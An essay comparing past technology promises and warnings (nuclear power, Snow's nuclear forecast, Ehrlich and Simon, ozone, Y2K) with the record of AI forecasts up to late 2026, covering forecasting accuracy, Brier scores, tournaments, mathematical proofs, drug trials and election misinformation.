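In 1984, the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested whether instructions could make people judge evidence more evenly. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Participants given no special instructions thought the study that supported their own view was better, and became more convinced of that view. Telling people to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, made no real difference.

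Another group received a more specific instruction, which was to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. These participants did not favour the study they agreed with, and their views did not become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better than a general instruction to be fair in a second experiment, where people chose questions to test a guess about someone's personality. People apparently don't notice their own bias while trying to be objective, but they can follow a concrete procedure.

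The same procedure works for arguments about AI. When asked what was wrong with a text they had read, one of Field's participants objected that nobody can predict the future by extending a line on a graph. Someone who accepts that objection to a forecast of dangerous AI should also apply it to Amodei's forecast of a doubled lifespan, which extends a past trend too. They might still decide that one trend is more likely to continue, but they would need to say why. Someone who rejects a 5% chance of extinction because it has never happened should try the same argument on a tenfold acceleration of biology, which has never happened either.

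A reader can also try the procedure on Field's survey. Suppose the response rate and the size of the correlation had been the same, but the experts who knew least about AI safety had been the most worried. Some people who fear AI would have pointed out that only 10% of those contacted had replied, and that a correlation of 0.23 explains very little. Some people who don't fear it would have cited the result as proof that ignorance causes panic.

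## How earlier promises and warnings about technology turned out

People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe often cite past warnings that came to nothing, while those who doubt that it will cure most diseases cite broken promises. Nuclear technology provides examples of both. In the 1950s and 1960s, prominent people predicted that it would make electricity almost free and that nuclear bombs would soon start going off. Neither happened.

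### Free electricity and exploding bombs

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children could expect "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected famines to end, travel to become fast and safe, and people to live far longer. Nuclear reactors now produce about a tenth of the world's electricity, and customers still pay for it by the unit.

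In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, the historian Thomas Wellock concludes that Strauss probably meant fission, which splits atoms and powers today's reactors, but was speaking only for himself. Strauss's defenders say he meant fusion, which joins atoms and doesn't yet power any commercial plant. The fusion programme was secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have named it. But Wellock found no sign in Strauss's papers that he meant fusion, and the speech concentrated on fission. When radio interviewers asked a few days later about commercial power from reactors, Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. A year later, when he revealed the fusion programme, he called fusion power a very long-range prospect.

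Electricity companies were more critical of the promise than some of the press. William Laurence, a science reporter at the *New York Times*, expected nuclear fuel to become so cheap within ten years that only hydroelectric power could compete. The president of an electricity company in Cleveland called unmetered power a myth, because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. He was right. Nuclear fuel turned out to be cheaper than coal, but customers also have to pay for the reactors, which are expensive to build.

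C. P. Snow, an English novelist who had trained as a scientist, gave an equally confident warning in December 1960. The Federation of American Scientists newsletter *State Department in Statement to FAS Eases Restrictions on Government Scientists* (1961) contains a long extract from his speech. Snow said that unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear weapons, China and several other countries would have them within six years at most, and some of the bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty, reasoning that if enough countries made enough bombs, accident, folly or madness would set some off.

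That reasoning supports "eventually" but not "within ten years". For a 95% chance of an explosion within ten years, the risk has to be about 26% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.95

Snow gave no evidence that the risk was that high.

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strauss: electricity too cheap to meter | "Our children" | It did not happen |
| Strauss: great famines only a matter of history | "Our children" | Largely true today, but tens of millions starved in China around 1960 |
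| Strauss: far longer lives | "Our children" | US life expectancy has risen from about 70 to 79 |
| Snow: China has nuclear weapons | Six years | China tested its first bomb in 1964 |
| Snow: several other countries have them too | Six years | Few countries joined |
| Snow: some of the bombs go off | Ten years | No nuclear explosions except in tests |

Strauss did better on his other predictions than on electricity. The Atlantic Council (2018) judged that much of what he forecast had come true, including faster travel and better health.

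Snow's forecast is harder to score because it applied only if there was no agreement on nuclear weapons. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing them everywhere except underground. Snow had suggested a ban on all tests as a first step, so the treaty was only part of the agreement he wanted. The American and Soviet stockpiles nearly doubled during the 1960s, which by his reasoning should have made an explosion more likely. "Certainty" was far too strong, but the outcome would not have refuted a forecast of 20%.

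In the same speech, Snow said more hopefully that it was just as certain that scientists already knew enough to transform the lives of half the world's people within living memory, and that only the will was missing. Unlike his warning, which predicted what would happen and gave a date, this claim was about what people could do, so it would still be true if nobody did it.

In the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, the political scientist John Mueller lists Snow's forecast among many failed warnings about nuclear weapons. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell said that, unless something unforeseeable happened, the world would see the end of human life, a collapse into barbarism, or a single world government by the end of the century. In 1960 John F. Kennedy said that as many as 20 countries might be able to make nuclear weapons by the 1964 presidential election. Mueller concludes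 that either people have been extraordinarily lucky or they overstated the risks.

Mueller also accepts that fear of nuclear weapons led to safer practices, which is a third possible explanation. Because he chose warnings that failed, his list can't show what share of all warnings fail.

Decades without a nuclear war do rule out some estimates of the risk. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been the same in every year since then, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would be:

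At 10% a year: 0.9^77 ≈ 0.0003
At 1% a year: 0.99^77 ≈ 0.46
At 0.1% a year: 0.999^77 ≈ 0.93

Anyone who put the risk of nuclear war at 10% a year was almost certainly wrong. But the absence of nuclear war so far is only twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%, so it does little to show which of those two estimates is right. The difference matters because a risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century.

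### Larger collections of forecasts

Scoring a whole list of predictions is better than picking out a few embarrassing ones, which are easy to find. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from remarkable success to baffling failure. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that the experts judged about 45% of the forecasts accurate.

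The most successful forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and widespread use of computers in business. The least successful included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations to arrive, though he notes that they were ambiguous about how far they were trying to predict the future. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45% of them arrived, their average Brier score would be:

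0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

Answering 50% every time would have earned a better score, 0.25. But many of the forecasts were vague, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 what they expected, so it's hard to tell how difficult the forecasting was.

Kahn was also pessimistic about nuclear weapons. Mueller quotes him as thinking it "most unlikely" that the world could live with an uncontrolled arms race for decades. So Kahn probably overestimated both inventions and dangers, although treaties did bring the arms race under some control.

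Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reports that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to computing already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, which gave forecasters a lasting trend to extend. This record gives only limited support to a forecast of AI cures, because the cures also depend on medicine, where Kahn and Wiener did much worse.

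Older predictions had a similar success rate. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Experts did little better than anyone else, and predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change. But forecasts of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than forecasts of the technology itself. Forecasts of AI utopia and AI catastrophe are both about effects, so this is a reason to doubt both.

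*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from documents on technology, the economy, population, energy, the environment and natural resources. They were more accurate than uninformed guesses. Forecasts based on trends were more accurate than those based on expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Events were as likely to happen before the forecast date as after it.

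Mullins found no difference in accuracy between forecasts for 10 years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years, although an earlier study by the same company had found that technology forecasts became less accurate beyond ten years. The scoring rule may partly explain why the results differ. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, Mullins counted it as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a thirty-year forecast by nine. The analysts also failed to verify more than 40% of the usable forecasts, and the ones they left out may have been vaguer than the rest.

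### Boomsters and doomsters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. Some were "boomsters", who trusted human ingenuity to overcome any shortage, and others were "doomsters", who expected growing populations to use up the Earth's resources. Tetlock found that optimists and pessimists were about equally accurate.

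How the experts reasoned mattered more. Tetlock found that "foxes", who drew on many smaller ideas, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea. So an expert who explained most things by ingenuity was likely to do badly, as was one who explained most things by scarcity. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, notes that specialist knowledge made the experts more confident without making them much more accurate. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says the main finding was that experts were seriously overconfident.

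Most of those forecasts covered five years or less. *Long range subjective probability* revisits questions that Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997, some of which covered 25 years. Specialists were better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore help with some long-range dangers, although these changes were slow and had causes that experts already understood.

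No large dataset appears to score forecasts of good and bad outcomes separately. Kahn and Wiener's list consists mostly of welcome inventions, with no matching list of disasters. Tetlock's comparison of boomsters and doomsters sorts people by their outlook, and a doomster can still predict good news. Mullins recorded six features of each forecast, but not whether the outcome would be welcome. The documents Mullins used include *The Year 2000* and *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 warning about resources and population, so somebody could label each forecast as good or bad news. Until someone does, these studies give good evidence that forecasters of both kinds were overconfident, but almost none about which kind was worse.

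### Famines and the price of metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed millions of people that decade, including in Bangladesh and Cambodia, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. Farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice that produced much bigger harvests, and food production grew faster than the population.

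Ehrlich had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". If better farming prevented them, this part of the forecast was wrong too, even though his supporters could argue that warnings like his encouraged governments to act.

In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that growing scarcity would raise the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) over ten years. Simon expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages. The prices fell sharply, and Ehrlich paid Simon in 1990.

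Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, worked out who would have won the same bet in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. They also cite two earlier analyses, which reached different conclusions:

| Period | Winner |
|---|---|
| 1980 to 1990, the real bet | Simon |
| 1990 to 2000 | Simon |
| 98 ten-year periods between 1900 and 2007 | Ehrlich in 61% |
| 83 twenty-five-year periods between 1900 and 2007 | Ehrlich in 59% |
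| The whole 20th century | Simon |

Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky with his dates. The actual bet fell in one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich, who would have won in 61% of the 98 periods they studied. But those periods overlap, so that the decade starting in 1900, for example, shares nine years with the one starting in 1901. The data contain only about ten separate decades, which makes the 61% figure weak evidence that Ehrlich would usually win. Econlib's *A Longer Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet* describes a 2024 analysis by Hannah Ritchie, who also found that prices swung widely and that the winner depended on the decade.

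Metal prices also depend on wars, recessions and speculation, and they are a poor measure of famine. Simon's win therefore doesn't prove that resources will always be plentiful, and a win for Ehrlich would not have made his forecast of mass starvation correct.

In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on a list of environmental trends, such as the amount of fertile farmland per person. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on human welfare. Ehrlich and Schneider would have won on most of the measurable trends over the next ten years. But *Truth Serum* quotes researchers who counted farmland as a win for them simply because the population had grown. People can have less farmland each and still eat better if harvests improve. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore each be right about the measure they chose, and the choice of measure may decide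 who seems to have won.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so all past forecasts of extinction will have failed, whether the danger was tiny or enormous.

In 2010 the researchers Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that history looks safer than it was because some catastrophes prevent the existence of anyone who could observe them. They called this effect the "anthropic shadow". Suppose that half of 100 Earth-like planets suffer a huge asteroid strike, that a strike prevents intelligent life from ever appearing in 80% of cases, and that intelligent life appears on all the other planets. Astronomers will then exist on 50 planets without a strike and 10 with one. On only 10 of these 60 planets, or 17%, will they find a strike in their planet's past, although the real rate was 50%.

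If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability that it leaves no observers, the general formula is:

Share of observers who find a catastrophe in their past = P × (1 − Q) / (1 − P × Q)

The share equals P, with no distortion, when Q is 0, and it is zero when Q is 1, however common the catastrophe is.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts that we couldn't find a catastrophe of that kind in our own past, but argues that this doesn't bias estimates of the risk. One reason to agree with him is that our survival is evidence about the risk. Suppose the risk of extinction over a century is either 0% or 50%, and both seem equally likely beforehand. Survival is twice as likely if the risk is 0%, so survivors should raise their probability that it was 0% from 50% to 67%.

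Defenders of the anthropic shadow may reply that survivors learn nothing from their survival, because they could not have observed anything else. A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie counts against this. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and they all miss. She could never have observed her own death, but she would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. The case for treating survival as evidence is strongest for recent dangers such as nuclear weapons, because many people were already alive when the danger began and could have estimated their chances of surviving it.

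Even if the anthropic shadow is real, it applies only to disasters that would leave few or no people to remember them, so it can't excuse most failed warnings. A nuclear explosion in one city, or a famine that killed hundreds of millions, would have left billions of people alive, so Snow's and Ehrlich's forecasts count as ordinary failures.

### Forecasts that change what happens

A warning can lead people to prevent the disaster it describes. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the gases. Countries have since ended nearly all production, and scientists expect the layer to recover over the coming decades. In 2009 Paul Newman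 and colleagues simulated a world without the agreement and found that about two-thirds of the ozone would be gone by 2065. Counting Molina and Rowland's warning as a false alarm because most of the ozone is still there would be a mistake.

With the year 2000 bug, it is harder to tell whether action prevented a disaster. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so engineers feared the programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Sceptics point out that some countries, such as Italy, did much less and also had few problems. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already fixed. Both sides may be partly right, in which case the warning was right about the fault but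 some of the money was wasted.

Promises about technology can attract money and talent that help fulfill them. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling. Chipmakers came to use his forecast as a timetable for their research, so it partly caused the progress it described. This may be another reason Kahn and Wiener did so well on computers. But investment doesn't guarantee success. Nuclear power received generous government support, but it never delivered the promised electricity "too cheap to meter".

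A warning can also bring a danger closer. Snow said in his own speech that scientists in the Second World War felt they had to build nuclear bombs because the Nazis might be building them. A promise can undermine itself if people stop taking precautions because they expect a cure. So nobody can correct the historical record simply by counting more warnings and fewer promises as successes.

Forecasts without deadlines are also hard to judge. Strauss said only that "our children" would have unmetered electricity, and his defenders later stretched this to his children's children's children. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, found that most predictions by the futurist Alvin Toffler were too vague to score. Snow and Ehrlich gave dates, so their errors are easy to see. A comparison of famous promises with famous warnings may therefore favour the promises, because a promise without a deadline can't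 be shown to have failed. Some warnings also lack deadlines, such as the political theorist Hans Morgenthau's 1979 claim that the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war.

### How much a quiet outcome proves

Suppose an alarmist gives a disaster a 30% chance if nobody acts and a 3% chance if people take precautions. A sceptic gives it a 1% chance either way. People take the precautions, and the disaster doesn't happen. The sceptic may feel vindicated, but the alarmist had given this outcome a 97% chance, almost as high as the sceptic's 99%.

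If an observer thought beforehand that the two were equally likely to be right, the probability that the alarmist is right should now be:

0.97 / (0.97 + 0.99) ≈ 0.495

The quiet outcome has moved the observer from 50% to 49.5%. If nobody had taken precautions and nothing had happened, the figure would have fallen to about 41%, because the alarmist gave that result only a 70% chance:

0.70 / (0.70 + 0.99) ≈ 0.41

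The difference grows over many cases. Suppose the alarmist and the sceptic each repeat their own estimates for a series of unrelated dangers, and none of the disasters happens. If nobody takes precautions, the probability that the alarmist is right falls below 10% after seven cases. If people take precautions every time, it takes 108 cases.

The sceptic can fairly object that this makes the alarmist's warnings too hard to disprove. However many years passed without a disaster, the alarmist could claim that the precautions had worked. The alarmist should at least have to state both the 30% and the 3% in advance. Observers also need evidence other than whether the disaster happened. They can look at near misses, or at places where nobody took precautions, as sceptics did with Italy and the year 2000 bug.

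Near misses are useful because they should happen more often than disasters. Suppose an alarmist puts the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at 1% a year, a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, and they agree that one dangerous accident in ten would lead to an explosion. The alarmist must then expect a dangerous accident in about 10% of years, and the sceptic in about 1%.

| What happens over 20 years | Chance if the alarmist is right | Chance if the sceptic is right |
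|---|---|---|
| No explosion | 82% | 98% |
| No dangerous accident | 12% | 82% |

If the sceptic were right, twenty years without an explosion would be only slightly more likely than if the sceptic were wrong, but going that long without even a dangerous accident would be nearly seven times as likely.

Snow's warning looks better by this test than its outcome suggests. In January 1961, about a month after his speech, an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later concluded that a single simple switch had prevented one of them from exploding. Bombers also crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. Those crashes set off the conventional explosives in several hydrogen bombs and scattered radioactive material, but caused no nuclear explosion.

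A sceptic could answer that the safety features worked every time. That is why the two sides need to agree beforehand on how many near misses they would expect to turn into disasters. They also need to know about the accidents, but the public did not see Jones's conclusion until 2013.

Forecasters can make intermediate predictions that come true or fail long before the final outcome. Molina and Rowland's theory implied that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons would reach the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone there. In 1987 scientists flew instruments towards the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose. This provided strong evidence for the warning without anyone having to wait for most of the ozone to disappear.

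Promises should have to pass intermediate tests too. Electricity can't become nearly free unless power stations and cables do too. Strauss's audience could have asked when he expected power stations and cables to become that cheap, and checked a few years later whether their costs were falling fast enough.

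## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

The final deadlines for most utopian and catastrophic forecasts about AI are still years or decades away, but many smaller forecasts have already passed their deadlines. Some were about what AI would be able to do, and others were about the good or harm it would cause. The two kinds need separate scores, because an AI system may be able to design a promising drug or break into a test network without yet having cured anyone or stolen any money.

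### Olympiad gold and other surprises

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and subject experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four results in AI:

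| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

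If we treat each result as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' average Brier score is about 0.82 and the experts' about 0.58. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time. The four mistakes were not independent, because language models improved faster than participants expected and this affected every question.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and such rules work well on those questions.

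AI researchers also expected slower progress in mathematics. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them when it would be feasible for AI to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced $1 million prizes in 2000. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that this would be feasible within 27 years, or by around 2050. For proving theorems that top journals would publish, the forecast gave a 50% chance within 22 years.

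Less than three years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to Quanta Magazine, a formal check in the programming language Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and the Lean community verified it the next day.

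Slow adoption doesn't explain the error in the researchers' forecast, because Grace's team defined "feasible" to mean that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task within a year if it chose to. The wording of the questions did affect the dates. For machines that outdo people at every task, researchers asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% mark 17 years away, while those asked to give a probability for each year put it 34 years away. But an effect of that size doesn't account for the error either, since even half of the 27-year forecast would have been far too long.

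### Why the same forecast could score well or badly

Experts were still cautious two years later. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2030, a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

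Many of those who gave low probabilities pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. One solution every 25 years is a chance of about 4% a year. From September 2025, when the survey closed, that rate would give:

By the end of 2027: 1 − 0.96^2.3 ≈ 9%
By the end of 2030: 1 − 0.96^5.3 ≈ 19%
By the end of 2040: 1 − 0.96^15.3 ≈ 46%

The first two figures almost match the median expert's forecasts. This may be a coincidence, but the chance the experts gave AI over the next five years is about the same as the base rate for anyone at all.

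Many forecasters also doubted that success at the Olympiad meant much. One mathematician on the panel noted that Olympiad problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques, while a Millennium Prize problem can take a whole career. The objection was sensible, and people should apply that kind of scrutiny to bold claims, but it led to the wrong conclusion about how soon AI could solve a Millennium Prize problem.

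Whether the 10% forecast for 2027 was bad depends on the rules for settling the question, which Murphy and colleagues set out in the panel's working paper. The answer is "yes" if the Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that AI has found a solution, or that people have found one and testify to substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably could not have produced it without AI. Without a credible report from the institute, the answer is "no".

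Claude's contribution to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would probably count as substantial help. Alpöge describes choosing the approach and guiding the early work, but writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's approval is less certain. MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems* lists the Riemann hypothesis as solved, but notes that the institute still labels it "active". Under the prize rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians, so the institute can't award a prize for either proof by the end of 2027. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance", but expects understanding the proof to be arduous.

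The organisers could accept a statement like this as a credible report, or they could wait for a prize. AI will have done the same mathematics either way, but the 10% forecast will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 if they settle the question as "no" and a terrible 0.81 if they settle it as "yes".

Forecasters who read the rules closely took the delay into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, so the 2% doesn't show that he was sceptical about AI. The median expert's 20% for 2030 is therefore a better sign of how much experts underestimated AI, though the rules probably lowered that figure too.

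A remark that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025 influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved one about two months after that year and a half ended, so Hassabis was nearly right about the timing but wrong about the company. Anyone who ignored the remark because Hassabis sells AI would have missed useful evidence.

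A stricter Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium problem* (2024), requires an AI to solve one independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Before the 2026 proofs, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and about a 27% chance of this happening before 2030.

### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely have made better forecasts over a single year. The research group Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop by the end of 2025. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

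| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
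| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about two benchmarks, a little too optimistic about software and too cautious about the other two. This was partly luck. On FrontierMath, people who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model guessed about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards guessed about 10% too high.

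Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. If they were well calibrated, about 80% of those ranges should have contained it. Between 70% and 87% did on the five benchmarks, but only 58% did on AI revenue, so the respondents judged their uncertainty better for benchmark scores than for revenue.

The 2025 survey may have turned out differently from the 2022 tournament because its respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and could extend existing trends in AI performance. It may also matter that they were AI enthusiasts, while the tournament's superforecasters were generalists. So the tournament doesn't show that everyone underestimates AI.

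Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. Advances that the leaders promised within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd had some stake in the answer, having argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but admits to having also made forecasts that were too slow.

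Some of the people most worried about AI have overestimated how fast it would progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and, in one ending, kills humanity. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months.

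### Promised benefits

Medicine is the most important test of the utopian forecast, and it has barely begun. As of 2025, according to Murphy's team, US regulators had not approved any drug discovered with modern AI. In January 2025, Hassabis said he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later, he had moved the date to the end of 2026. His forecast about mathematics was much more accurate.

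There is some early evidence that AI helps develop drugs. A new drug has to pass three phases of trials, which test first its safety and then, from the second phase on, how well it works. Twenty-four AI-discovered molecules had completed the first phase by the end of 2023, and 80% to 90% had succeeded, compared with roughly 40% to 65% for drugs in general. In the second phase, the success rate was about 40%, no better than usual.

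Suppose AI raises success in the first phase from 50% to 85% and changes nothing else. With success rates of 40% in the second phase and 58% in the third, the chance that a drug passes all three is:

Before: 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 12%
With AI: 0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 20%

Most drugs would still fail. This would be a valuable improvement, but nowhere near the end of most disease.

The lack of cures so far doesn't refute the forecast that AI will produce them, because successful drugs take an average of 10.5 years to get from the first trial to approval. A drug that entered trials when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would on average reach patients in 2033. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence against catastrophic forecasts, so it is inconsistent to discount that absence while counting the missing cures against utopian forecasts.

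The median expert on LEAP expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 1.6% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2027 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters had been slower than experts to foresee AI's success in mathematics, but they were more hopeful about AI in medicine, expecting 45% in 2040.

The economic promises are hard to test as well. In 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years once most businesses were using it. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, which is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI has not yet caused an obvious jump in productivity growth, though we don't know what growth would have been without it.

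The US economy as a whole grew at a yearly rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, according to the government's revised estimate, which Axios reported in November 2026. Investment in AI contributed to this, but building a data centre adds to growth even if nobody ever does anything useful with it. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much investors expect from AI than of what AI has delivered.

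The record so far doesn't prove sceptics right either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, an effect too small to see in one year's figures. Karger and colleagues also asked economists for their own forecasts. The economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive, so faster progress in AI will not settle most of their disagreement.

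The tournament participants were too optimistic about climate technology. For 2024, superforecasters expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

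The same people therefore expected too little of AI and too much of climate technology. General optimism or pessimism can't explain both errors. They possibly arose because companies can copy better software at once but have to build hydrogen plants one at a time. If so, forecasters should expect AI's benefits to arrive later when they depend on factories, clinics and trials. However, two technologies are a small sample, and forecasters have often been too pessimistic about solar power.

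### Warnings of harm

Before the 2024 elections, many people feared that fake videos and recordings made with AI would deceive voters on a huge scale. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most serious global risk over the next two years, partly because of AI. Some deception did happen. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote.

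The predicted flood of AI-generated election misinformation did not happen. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the false information its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Meta has an interest in playing down the problem, and fact-checkers miss some false content. Precautions may also have helped. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests to make images of the US candidates in the month before the election.

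In February 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Machine-written spam later became common, but only after companies released much better models.

Warnings about computer attacks have held up better, although some of the harm came later than expected. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published by 26 researchers in 2018, looked about five years ahead and warned that AI would make attacks cheaper and more common by automating skilled work. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

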